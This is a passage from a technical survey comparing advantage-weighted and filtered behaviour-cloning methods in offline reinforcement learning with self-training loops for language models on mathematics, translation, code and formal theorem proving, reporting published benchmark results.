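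They compared AWR with reward-weighted regression, the 2007 method of Peters and Schaal, and with several standard algorithms. These included proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that, like D4PG, trains its policy to choose actions to which a critic assigns high values. The table gives the average final return over five training runs.

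| Task | Reward-weighted regression | PPO | SAC | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 406 | 2,617 | 5,805 | 5,813 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 2,769 | 3,405 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 9,297 | 9,136 |
| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 5,909 | 5,067 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8,048 | 4,996 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 121 | – | 229 |

AWR and SAC performed about equally on Walker2d, given that their returns varied by about 500 between runs. AWR scored well below SAC on Humanoid, the most complex body, and generally needed more experience than SAC to reach a given return. It beat PPO on every task. Reward-weighted regression failed on all the walking and running tasks, although it beat PPO on LunarLander, where the agent chooses among a few discrete thruster commands.

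AWR's return on Walker2d is fourteen times that of reward-weighted regression, though both methods clone with exponential weights. To find the cause, Peng and colleagues removed parts of AWR one at a time. Performance fell noticeably without the baseline V(s), which keeps easy states from dominating the weights. Training on only the latest batch, instead of the whole buffer, made learning unstable, perhaps because the networks overfitted to 2,000 time steps. Replacing the blended returns with plain totals did less harm than either of these changes. They reported these results as learning curves, so the size of each effect is hard to state.

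Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR) also reports results on imitating motion-capture recordings, scored from 0 to 1. On a humanoid spin kick, AWR reached 0.77, PPO 0.70 and reward-weighted regression 0.05. On a simulated dog's trot, all three reached 0.86. Reward-weighted regression can therefore control a body with many joints when the movement is regular, and AWR's additions matter more for acrobatics.

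AWR can run offline without changes because a fixed dataset replaces the replay buffer. Peng and colleagues trained it on a million time steps per task, recorded from policies trained with SAC. It matched or beat the policies that produced the data, and it performed about as well as two more complicated methods designed for offline use. Plain behaviour cloning often beat standard off-policy methods on the same data. However, the data came from competent policies, so it contained little bad behaviour to reject.

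### Critic-regularized regression and its filters

Wang and colleagues used harder data, including failed episodes from early in training. Their method, critic-regularized regression (CRR), replaces the observed return with a critic's estimate, which protects it from lucky payoffs like those of the two-armed slot machine. To estimate the advantage of a recorded action, the algorithm samples several actions from the current policy in the same state and subtracts the critic's average value for them from its value for the recorded action.

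The binary version keeps a recorded action only if this advantage is positive. The exponential version weights each action by exp(advantage/β), capped at 20. The critic and the policy train together, so a recorded action's advantage changes as the policy does.

| Task | Plain cloning | D4PG | CRR, exponential | CRR, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 386 | 855 | 664 | 860 |
| Walker Walk | 417 | 939 | 901 | 936 |
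| Cheetah Run | 407 | 308 | 577 | 453 |
| Manipulator Insert Ball | 385 | 154 | 625 | 654 |
| Humanoid Run | 382 | 1 | 586 | 412 |

Which version is better depends on the task. The binary filter was clearly better on Cartpole. The exponential weights were clearly better on Humanoid Run, and they also scored higher on a task in which a humanoid runs down a corridor, with 918 against 484 for the binary filter.

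Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by the amount of data each version uses. On Humanoid Run, the binary filter kept only 10 to 12 per cent of the recorded actions. A stricter filter, which kept a recorded action only if it beat the best of the sampled ones, retained 2 to 5 per cent and scored 226, well below plain cloning. They argue that a strict filter suits a simple body, which needs few examples, because it removes bad actions that exponential weights would include, but that a humanoid needs many examples, including mediocre ones. This fits the results, but they did not test it by varying the size of the dataset while holding the filter fixed.

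Part of the gap between CRR and plain cloning comes from how CRR chooses actions after training. The trained policy proposes several actions, and the algorithm samples one with probability proportional to exp(value/β), using the critic's value estimates. All the published CRR scores include this step, which generally raised them, so they reflect the benefits of both weighted training and using the critic to choose actions.

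Several related methods change the source of the advantage or the training of the critic. MARWIL (2018), much like AWR, uses exponential weights and observed returns minus a learned state value, but it was designed for fixed historical data. BAIL (2019) also relies on observed returns, but it clones only the best recorded actions. AWAC (2020) has the same policy update as exponential CRR, but it is meant to give online learning a faster start by using recorded data.

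Implicit Q-learning (IQL), published in 2021, keeps the exponentially weighted policy update and changes the critic. The critics in CRR and AWAC evaluate the policy's own actions in the next state, some of which may not be in the dataset. IQL avoids this by fitting a state value V(s) to the values of recorded actions with an uneven penalty. The penalty is τ times the squared error when V is too low and 1 − τ times the squared error when V is too high. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, ordinary regression gives V = 0.5, while τ = 0.9 gives V = 0.9. The critic then uses the next state's V in its target, so it approximates the value of the best recorded action without evaluating unrecorded ones.

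### One improvement step or many

In the exact theory, another round of policy improvement never makes the policy worse, but with a fixed dataset it often does. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared three schedules on the same data. The one-step version estimates the values of the policy that recorded the data and improves on that policy once. The multi-step version repeats this process, each time estimating the values of the latest policy from the same data. The iterative version alternates between single gradient updates of the critic and the policy, as most offline algorithms do. All three used a KL penalty rather than weighted cloning to keep the policy near the data, so the table isolates the effect of the schedule.

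| Dataset | One step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

A single step of exponentially weighted cloning also did well on some datasets. On Hopper medium-replay it scored 94.1, compared with 21.2 for plain cloning and 48.6 for the best iterative method in an earlier benchmark. On the medium datasets it did worse than the single step with a KL penalty.

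Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify two causes of the decline. The first is that as the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour, less of the data is relevant to what it would do, so the estimates of its value become noisier. This would happen even with a new dataset of the same kind at every step. The second, which they call iterative error exploitation, comes from reusing the same data. When the critic overestimates the value of an action, the policy chooses that action more often. The next critic repeats the overestimate, and the policy moves further towards the action. The algorithm ends up optimising the errors as if they were an extra reward.

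They illustrate this with a grid in which one state always gives a reward of 1 and many others give −0.5 on average, with noise of standard deviation 1. A bad state visited once has a 7 per cent chance of appearing better than the good one, so about three in fifty such states will. If the data include 25 visits to each state, the noise in each average falls to 0.2 and this mistake becomes almost impossible. In their run, the policy was best after one step, and later steps moved it towards bad states that looked good.

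A control experiment on HalfCheetah supports this account. The critic used in training increasingly overestimated values. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also trained new critics from scratch on separate recordings. These critics did not share the upward bias, although their squared errors grew as the policy moved away from the data.

Several steps help on the random datasets. A random policy covers many states, which keeps the errors small, but it seldom follows a good action with another good one, so its values are a poor guide to what a better policy could achieve. Further steps spread information about reward back to earlier states. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium recordings of HalfCheetah, surprisingly few medium ones were enough for a single step to do better than several.

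### How much of the critic reaches the policy

A good critic is useful only if the policy learns from it. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) studied these two steps separately by training a critic, freezing it, and then using it to obtain policies in three ways. The first was AWR's weighted cloning. The second, DDPG+BC, moves the policy's action in the direction that raises the critic's value, while a cloning term keeps it near the data. The third clones the data without weights, samples several actions from the clone and takes the one with the highest value. The study varied the amounts of data for the critic and the policy separately, across eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

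DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in fifteen of sixteen comparisons, which used two kinds of critic per environment. The margin depended heavily on the data. With the IQL critic, on recordings of a walking body made by exploratory policies, AWR scored 99, sampling from the clone 140 and DDPG+BC 191. On D4RL's Hopper data with the same critic, AWR scored 53 and DDPG+BC 52. More data for the policy generally improved AWR, but on some tasks more data for the critic improved it little. DDPG+BC benefited from a better critic when its cloning term was weak enough.

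Park and colleagues give several reasons. Weighted cloning produces actions that lie between recorded ones, so it can't choose actions outside the range of the data, even if the critic rates them higher. Low temperatures also put most of the weight on a few examples. If one action in a thousand has weight e¹⁰ and the rest have weight e², that action has about three quarters of the total. In a maze with a small dataset, AWR's training loss at a low temperature kept falling while its loss on held-out data rose.

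Their remaining reason applies only to continuous control, where a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. If a state appears only once in the data, the best fit is its one recorded action, whether that action's weight is 0.1 or 20. A network flexible enough to fit every state separately can therefore imitate every action as if there were no weights. The weights have their intended effect only when the network cannot fit every action, either because one state has several recorded actions or because the network treats similar states alike.

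The results in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024) do not support a rule as broad as Park and colleagues' advice against weighted cloning in any setting. On six maze datasets with large networks, AWAC scored 425 in total and TD3+BC, a close relative of DDPG+BC, scored 338. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, the two were level. The two papers may disagree because Park and colleagues froze the critic. In AWAC and TD3+BC, the policy's actions are used to compute the critic's targets, so a policy that strays further from the data can also make the critic worse.

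Cetin and colleagues mainly studied a different failure, which occurred when they merged data from different tasks. They collected recordings of bodies trained for tasks such as standing, walking and running, and recalculated the rewards for one target task. AWAC could learn to make a humanoid stand using any one of the three sets, but it failed almost completely when they were merged, even though the merged data included everything it had learned from before. Averaged over the humanoid tasks, merging reduced AWAC's return from 71 per cent of the best recorded return to 18 per cent, and IQL's from 75 to 26.

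One suspected cause was the weighting itself. AWAC divides each weight by the sum of the weights in its minibatch, the small random group of examples used for each update. A minibatch of bad actions therefore has as much total influence as a minibatch of good ones, which biases the result, and a few large weights make the updates noisy. To remove this problem, Cetin and colleagues drew examples with probabilities proportional to their weights and then cloned them without weights, but performance did not improve.

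Larger networks improved performance on the merged humanoid data. The original policies had two hidden layers of 256 units, as is common in this field. With five layers of 1,024 units, a slightly deeper critic and an ensemble of five critics, AWAC reached 88 per cent and IQL 92 per cent. Most of the gain came from network size. Weighted cloning still trains the policy to fit much irrelevant behaviour, because even bad actions usually keep a small positive weight, and a small network may lack the capacity to fit this behaviour and also learn the target task.

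Cetin and colleagues also used the critic when running the policy, by sampling fifty actions from the policy and taking the one with the highest estimated value. With the larger networks, this raised AWAC's score on a four-legged body from 87 to 96 but lowered it on the humanoid from 88 to 79. Only the four-legged data included broad exploration, which fits the pattern of extrapolation error, where searching for the highest value helps if the data cover the alternatives and does harm otherwise.

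### Joining parts of different trajectories

Many datasets contain no complete example of good behaviour, only good parts of different recordings. Suppose a dataset contains three equally large groups of recordings from a maze. The first group starts at the entrance, reaches a junction and takes the wrong turn. The second also starts at the entrance but goes straight to a dead end. The third starts at the junction and takes the correct turn. Recordings in the third group earn 1, and all the others earn 0. Together the recordings cover the full route from the entrance, but no single recording follows it.

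A filter on whole trajectories keeps only the recordings that begin at the junction, so the policy learns nothing about the entrance. Weights based on total observed returns do no better, because both first moves earned 0. A critic that learns from its own predictions solves the problem. It values the junction at 0.5, since half of the recorded turns there are right, so it values the move to the junction at 0.5 and the dead end at 0. Either a filter or exponential weights can then select the good move. Weighted cloning can therefore join trajectories only when its weights come from a critic of this kind.

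Long mazes need more than one improvement step. If the route has ten junctions and the recorded policy has a one-half chance of turning correctly at each, the value at the entrance is about 0.001, which estimation errors can easily hide. Repeated improvement raises the value at each junction towards 1. This probably explains the scores on D4RL's AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal. The one-step method scored between 0 and 0.3 on the four medium and large datasets, while IQL scored between 54 and 83 with large networks in experiments by Cetin and colleagues. The networks differed too, so this is not a controlled comparison.

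Another approach is to tell the policy how well each recording turned out. A return-conditioned policy learns the probability of an action given the state and the return that followed, and at test time the user asks for a high return. By Bayes' rule, with π_old as the recorded policy and g as the requested return,

π(a | s, g) = π_old(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Conditioning a policy on a return of g also reweights recorded behaviour. Filtered cloning has the same form, with "a return of at least g" in place of "a return of g". In practice, unlike filtered cloning, the return-conditioned policy also trains on poor recordings, from which it may learn how the robot's body moves.

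*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) compared these approaches with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the critic's values for unrecorded actions. The paper's filter kept the best tenth of the trajectories or, in AntMaze, all the successful ones. In the Kitchen tasks, a simulated arm performs chores such as opening a microwave.

| Tasks | Plain cloning | Filtered cloning | Return-conditioned | Goal-conditioned | Conservative Q-learning |
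|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 39.6 | 56.2 | 54.7 | – | 63.0 |
| AntMaze | 16.7 | 41.4 | 25.6 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Kitchen | 51.5 | 36.7 | 1.0 | 54.0 | 48.2 |

Filtered cloning is a strong baseline for such a simple method. On medium-expert data it averaged 104, more than conservative Q-learning, because the filter could separate the expert's recordings from the rest. On random data it averaged 3, since the best tenth of random behaviour is still poor. One small Kitchen dataset consists entirely of recordings of people completing every chore. Plain cloning scored 65 on it and filtered cloning scored 4, presumably because the filter discarded nine tenths of these good demonstrations.

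The goal-conditioned policy in the table receives a target location or arrangement instead of a return. Its AntMaze score is evidence against the view that only a critic can join trajectories. Emmons and colleagues suggest that spatial information helps the network generalise from one route to another. However, the policy needs to know the goal, while the other methods receive only rewards. The AntMaze score for conservative Q-learning comes from an earlier publication. When Emmons and colleagues tried to reproduce it, they reached only 11, which suggests that critic-based methods can be fragile.

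In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) tested whether methods could join parts of separate recordings. A simulated point had to reach a goal around a wall, and the data contained the first and second halves of the route in separate recordings. A simple return-conditioned policy did almost as well as methods with critics, but only because it copied the most common first move. When the researchers added recordings that started in another direction, the policy no longer outperformed filtered cloning. A version that took the whole history as input failed even on the original data, because every recording that began at the start continued past the turn.

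They also prove that methods based on whole trajectories may need exponentially more data as tasks grow longer, even in a deterministic environment. A trajectory counts as good only if nearly every action in it is good. If the recorded policy picks the right action one time in ten, a run of twenty right actions occurs once in 10²⁰ trajectories. A method that uses a critic needs only examples of each separate action.

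### When every round brings new data

A loop that generates new answers each round avoids some of these problems. Brandfonbrener and colleagues noted in 2021 that fresh data prevent iterative error exploitation, because the policy tries actions whose value it overestimates and the results correct the estimates. For a language model, this protection depends on the scorer. If a verifier runs tests on each new program, an overrated program fails. If the scores come from a reward model that was trained once and is never updated, its errors carry over to new samples, and each round can exploit them further. The loop then still depends on a fixed dataset, the human ratings used to train the reward model.

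Fresh data also provide training examples in the states where the policy needs them. Park and colleagues trained IQL policies on six fixed datasets, let them continue with online practice, and compared their actions with those of expert policies. On many of the tasks, practice brought the policy closer to the expert in the states that the policy itself visited, but hardly changed its accuracy in the recorded states. The offline policies had already learned about as much as they could from the recordings, and failed in states missing from them. For a language model, the corresponding states are its own half-written answers, which the loop trains it to continue, whereas cloning human solutions trains it to continue other people's.

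Sampling several answers to each prompt removes another difficulty of continuous control, because the network sees good and bad actions in the same state. The weights then determine how strongly it imitates each one, and a filter gives the bad ones no weight. However, language models can still memorise a small set of selected answers, and a strict filter makes that set smaller. The results on Humanoid Run and the Kitchen demonstrations suggest that developers should judge a filter's threshold partly by how many examples pass it.

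Peng and colleagues varied the size of AWR's buffer, which determines how long old samples are kept, from 5,000 to 500,000 time steps. Small buffers made training unstable. Large ones made it steadier but slower, because the KL limit ties the policy to a mixture made up mostly of its older versions. The same choice of how long to keep samples arises when a language model's training loop adds each round's answers to all the earlier ones.

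New rounds do not by themselves solve the problem of joining partial successes. If one attempt at a proof is sound only in its first half and another only in its second, a filter on the final result discards both. A later round may happen to produce the two sound halves together, but training does not make either half more likely in the meantime. Rewarding the sound first half requires a critic or some other way of scoring incomplete answers.

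## Experiments with the generate, score and fine-tune loop in language models

Most language-model versions of reweighted cloning keep the batches of scored data from offline reinforcement learning, but replace the learned critic, the baseline and the soft exponential weights with a simple filter on whole answers.

With a right-or-wrong verifier, a filter is no worse than soft weights, because all correct answers have the same score. A critic is also less useful than in robotics, because scoring is usually deterministic. Dropping the baseline lets easy problems dominate training, so several methods limit how many answers they keep for each problem.

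Five methods from 2022 and 2023 established the loop, all using weights of 0 or 1. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on its own written reasoning about sums, common-sense questions and school mathematics. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) trained a chat assistant on the answers that a reward model scored highest. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) studied a single round of the loop on school mathematics and named it rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Gulcehre and colleagues applied ReST to translation, and Singh and colleagues applied their simplified version, ReST-EM, to mathematics and programming.

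| Method | Samples per prompt | Answers with weight 1 | Starting model for each round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | Correct | Original pretrained model | 16 on sums, 36 or more on school mathematics |
| RAFT | 8, 16 or 32 | The highest-scoring one | Latest model | 10 to 18 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 100 | Correct, one per distinct list of equations | Original pretrained model | 1 |
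| ReST | 25, 100 or 1,000 | Score above a rising threshold | Latest model | 1 or 2, each with up to 5 fits |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Correct, at most 10 per problem | Original pretrained model | Up to 3 |

The scores from these experiments are now out of date. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues already listed GPT-4 at 92 per cent on GSM8K, the standard set of school mathematics problems. Leading models have since come close to a perfect score on MATH, the harder set of competition problems used in the ReST-EM experiments, and they now easily solve introductory programming exercises like those in APPS, the other ReST-EM benchmark. The experiments are still useful for comparing versions of the loop on the same model.

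### Problems the model cannot yet solve

A filter provides no training signal for a problem if every attempt at it fails. Zelikman and colleagues encountered this early because their model, GPT-J, was weak and attempted each problem only once, with about ten worked examples as a guide. After several rounds, the model stopped solving new training problems.

To remedy this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. If the model then reached the answer, they added its reasoning to the training data without the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided. On addition, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1 per cent to 32 per cent. Without hints, the model made little progress on longer sums until it was good at shorter ones. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5 per cent of sums right, compared with 76.3 per cent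 for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working.

Hints also helped on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with five options. GPT-J scored 60.0 per cent when fine-tuned to answer directly, 68.8 with STaR but no hints, and 72.5 with hints. GPT-3, a model thirty times larger, scored 73.0 after direct fine-tuning. On GSM8K, dozens of rounds of STaR raised accuracy from 3.1 to 10.1 per cent without hints and 10.7 with them. Hints made little difference there because they yielded usable solutions to only 0.5 per cent of the training problems.

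In preliminary tests, Singh and colleagues found that giving the model the answer as a hint led to many more solutions with faulty reasoning but a correct answer, so they left hints out.

Another approach is to repair failed attempts. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trained agents that look up Wikipedia articles to answer questions. With three attempts per question, an agent solved only 37 per cent of its training questions. Cloning these successes raised its test accuracy from 20.0 to 27.6 per cent. A second model then read each failed attempt and the feedback from the environment, and wrote a corrected version. Adding the successful corrections to the training data raised accuracy to 29.6 per cent. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, cloning successes raised the success rate from 8.9 to 37.3 per cent, and corrections added another 14.1 points.

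The first benefit from corrections amounts to ten of the 500 test questions and could easily be chance. The second amounts to about 19 of 134 tasks and is harder to attribute to chance.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a theorem-proving model on proofs it got right the first time and on its successful repairs of failed ones. When a proof fails, the model keeps revising its latest attempt until one passes or the budget runs out. The model's typical mistakes change as it learns, so each round adds repairs of mistakes that earlier data did not contain.

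### The number of samples and their randomness

Sampling more solutions produces more correct ones, but many are near copies. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions to each of the 7,473 training questions. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, and kept only one of any that used the same equations in the same order. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the human solutions plus the remaining samples.

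| Model size (parameters) | Correct samples per question | Distinct correct samples | Accuracy with human solutions only | Accuracy with samples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.3 | 5.3 | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| 13 billion | 62.5 | 5.3 | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| 33 billion | 88.7 | 2.8 | 54.6% | 54.5% |

The largest model produced the most correct solutions, but training on them did not improve its accuracy. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, because the model mostly repeated the human solutions it had trained on. Training it on solutions pooled from five models raised its accuracy to 57.9 per cent, so it could still benefit from more varied solutions. Solutions pooled from the four smaller models raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 49.3 per cent.

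Keeping the duplicates made little difference to accuracy, which also suggests that the number of distinct solutions matters more than the total. The number of distinct solutions grows slowly as more samples are drawn. For the smallest model, 3 samples per question gave 1.4 distinct correct solutions and 100 samples gave 5.3.

RAFT shows similarly diminishing returns. In each round, Dong and colleagues sampled K answers to each of 2,048 prompts and trained the current model on the best answer to each. They show that the expected score of the best answer exceeds the average by at most an amount proportional to the square root of log K. Increasing K from 8 to 32 quadruples the number of samples but raises this limit by only 29 per cent. Training raised the model's average reward from 0.77 to 2.18 with K = 8 and to 2.33 with K = 32. The answers human raters preferred in the original data averaged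 1.87, and PPO, the policy-gradient method, reached 2.08 to 2.16 depending on its KL penalty.

Training achieved only part of the gain from choosing the best of several answers. At a sampling temperature of 1.0, the best of eight answers from the starting model scored 2.48 on average, while single answers from the final model averaged 2.14.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often. If the odds between two tokens are 4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they become about 7 to 1 at 0.7. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated samples are identical. Any method that relies on several different samples therefore needs a temperature above zero.

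Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 consistently made their model worse. It more often reached right answers through wrong reasoning, and on addition its written working degenerated until training stalled. Later experiments used temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 without these problems. Most of them used stronger models, and Yuan and colleagues' filter also checked the arithmetic within each solution. The best temperature therefore probably depends on how often the model reasons correctly and how much of each solution the filter can check.

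With a reward model, the choice of temperature involves a different trade-off, between reward and variety. When Dong and colleagues kept K at 8 and raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, the final reward fell slightly, from 2.20 to 2.14, but the answers became more varied. Raising K to 32 at the higher temperature increased the reward to 2.29. Gulcehre and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 because it often produced translations with a wide range of scores, which gives a filter more to choose between.

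### Rising thresholds in ReST

Each round of ReST consists of a Grow step followed by Improve steps. In the Grow step, the current model generates many translations of each source sentence, and the reward model scores them once. In an Improve step, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues ran several Improve steps on each batch because generating translations took more compute than reusing them.

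The threshold rose through 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on scores scaled from 0 to 1, and shorter runs skipped the lower values. Each step fine-tuned the previous step's model at a lower learning rate, because a higher threshold leaves less data and language models quickly overfit small datasets. Raising the threshold has much the same effect as lowering β in exponential weights.

The original human translations stayed in the data to keep the model from drifting too far, but they also had to pass the threshold. The results below are from a German-to-English benchmark, with scores multiplied by 100.

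| Training | Average reward score |
|---|---|
| Cloning human translations | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Second Grow step, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Online training with PPO | 71.6 |

Most of the first round's gain came from filtering. Adding 16 million unfiltered translations raised the score by 1.0 point, and filtering the same translations added 5.9 more. The second Grow step brought the total to 32 million, so the table cannot show whether its benefit came from a better model generating the data or from more data. On an in-house English-to-Chinese dataset, a second Grow step added only 0.8 points.

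The reward model that produced these scores also filtered the data and selected the best version of each model during training, so the scores probably overstate the gain in quality. Human raters preferred ReST to plain cloning but ranked its variants differently from the reward model.

Gulcehre and colleagues also tested a separate threshold for each sentence, since a common threshold can leave difficult sentences with no training examples. Results improved as they kept a smaller share of each sentence's top-scoring translations, down to about the best tenth. They were generally similar to the results with a common threshold, so the missing baseline seems to have done little harm on this task.

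The experiments also reintroduced a critic by replacing the cloning loss in the Improve step with several offline reinforcement-learning losses. One was an offline actor-critic method that used a learned state value, and another combined a state value with a KL penalty. Plain cloning on filtered data achieved the highest reward scores. Methods based on Q-values, which estimate the value of each possible next token, did worse than ordinary supervised training, and return-conditioned policies brought no notable improvement.

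Gulcehre and colleagues explain that value functions are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end of a sentence, because it is unclear which words contributed to it. They also mention sensitivity to settings and the limited range of translations generated in the Grow step. Q-learning has the added problem of choosing among 32,000 possible tokens at every step. Finally, they note that a deterministic task leaves little room for these methods to improve on cloning.

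This last explanation fits the evidence best for the methods that use a state value. On the training data, the rank correlation between their learned values and the reward scores was above 0.99, so the values fitted well but added little to a filter that already used the scores.

### One large round or several

The ReST-EM experiments can separate the effect of new rounds from that of more data. Singh and colleagues used PaLM 2 models, with 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. In each round, the current model generated 32 solutions per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem. The researchers checked the final answers to the mathematics problems and ran tests on the programs, then kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem.

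The cap partly replaces the missing baseline. If a model solves one problem in 30 of 32 attempts and another in 2, the easy problem supplies fifteen times as many training examples as the hard one without the cap, and five times as many with it. The cap thus shifts training partway from the gradient of the success rate towards the gradient of its logarithm, which gives hard problems more weight.

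On MATH, accuracy rose by 5.9 points for the smaller model and 6.3 for the larger one. The 0.4-point difference is too small to establish that larger models gain more, though Singh and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. The larger model did still benefit, unlike the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model on GSM8K.

To test whether repeating the loop helps, they had the original large model generate three times as many solutions per problem and trained on them in a single round. This gave 40.3 per cent on MATH, compared with 41.0 after two ordinary rounds and 41.9 after three. Two ordinary rounds used only two thirds as many samples as the large single round, so sampling from an improved model seems to help more than drawing extra samples from the original one.

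These differences are small, however. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, before counting variation from training. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, a model trained on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than one trained on 2,000. They attribute this to noise between runs, which they did not measure because repeating the runs was too expensive. The comparison therefore favours several rounds, but not conclusively.

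On APPS, the second round reduced accuracy on the benchmark's test problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has less than a third as many training problems as MATH. In the exact theory, a round never lowers the expected score on the training prompts, but this guarantee does not extend to other prompts.

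### Continuing from the latest model or restarting

Zelikman and colleagues restarted from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues compared this with continuing from the latest model. The two approaches gave similar results on APPS, but restarting was substantially better on HumanEval, which was not part of the training. A model that continues accumulates changes from every round, including those that help only with the training problems, while a restarted model is fine-tuned only once.

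Continuing may be safer when the prompts change between rounds. Dong and colleagues drew 2,048 prompts per round from a pool of about 82,000, so 18 rounds used fewer than 37,000 and few prompts were repeated. The model had less opportunity to memorise answers to particular prompts, and its fluency stayed fairly stable without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty kept the model closer to its starting point but lowered the final reward, from 2.14 with no penalty to 2.03 with the largest.

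*ProofOptimizer* (2025) also continues training from the latest model and changes its prompts between rounds. It trains a model to shorten 145,000 mathematical proofs. In each round, the model writes four shorter versions of each proof, and a proof checker identifies the shortest valid one. That version becomes a training example if it is at least a fifth shorter than the original, and the shortened proofs become the prompts for the next round.

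### Solutions from people and from other models

In their main experiments, Singh and colleagues found that a model's own solutions were better training data than human-written ones, but the data included up to ten model-written solutions per problem and only one human-written solution. To compare equal amounts of data, they took about 5,000 MATH problems that the model had solved at least once. They trained one model on a single human-written solution to each problem and another on a single model-written solution chosen at random. The model-written solutions gave higher accuracy. Using many solutions per problem and three rounds of the loop raised accuracy further.

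The model's own solutions may be easier for it to learn from than human solutions, because they resemble what it would already write. The comparison between the two covers only problems the model could solve, so human solutions may still be better for the rest.

In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt a model trained on competition problems to prove theorems in optimisation. They used language models to translate two textbooks into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Training on about 40,000 proof steps from these books made the model worse on a benchmark of 400 optimisation problems. Removing the passages that were least probable under the model reduced this decline but did not prevent it. The model still produced valid steps, but more of them brought it no closer to a proof.

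Li and colleagues then had the model find its own proofs of theorems from the books, Lean's standard library and a set of exercises, and trained it on the successful ones. The final model, which also learned from comparisons between useful and useless steps, solved more than 55 per cent of the benchmark. The experiment supports the idea that familiar style matters, although poor machine translations of the textbooks may also explain part of the initial decline.

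Training on a stronger model's solutions can work better still. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger model's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. Dong and colleagues got a similar result with the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 when it trained on its own best answers, and to 0.74 when it trained on answers from a larger LLaMA model. Familiarity is therefore only one consideration, and self-generated data are most useful when no stronger model is available.

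### Formal proofs

Theorem proving suits the loop because human-written formal proofs are scarce and Lean can check any number of new ones. In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the loop at a much larger scale than the 2022 and 2023 experiments. They used language models to translate mathematics problems written in ordinary language into Lean, then added an existing collection, for a total of 1.78 million statements to prove.

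Lin and colleagues ran eight rounds, in each of which a prover wrote 16 candidate proofs per statement. The first round used an existing prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL. After each round, they kept one valid proof for each solved statement, added the new proofs to those from earlier rounds and retrained the same base model. This is the strictest possible cap on proofs per statement, and it gives every solved statement the same weight.

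The final model solved 57.6 per cent of miniF2F, a benchmark of school and competition mathematics, when allowed 32 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL had solved 50.0 per cent. The difference of 7.6 points, or about 19 of the 244 test problems, is much larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.7 points. It is unclear how much of the difference came from repeating the loop, because Lin and colleagues added statements as the rounds went on and the older prover had trained on a different collection. Later provers have solved nearly all of miniF2F.

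They report that one pass of fine-tuning took about 12 hours on 4 graphics processors. Generating the proofs took 6 hours on 64 graphics processors, eight times as much processor time, and checking them took another 10 hours on 8,000 ordinary processors. An extra round therefore takes far more computing time for generation and checking than for training.

Even a single round can help considerably. *FormalML* (2025) reports a gain of about 20 per cent in first-attempt success after one round with eight proofs for each of 88,174 training problems. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), one round raised a conventionally trained prover's success rate from 30.0 to 40.3 per cent within 16 attempts, but only from 55.6 to 58.6 per cent within 4,000. Much of the benefit thus came from needing fewer attempts to prove theorems that the model could already prove.

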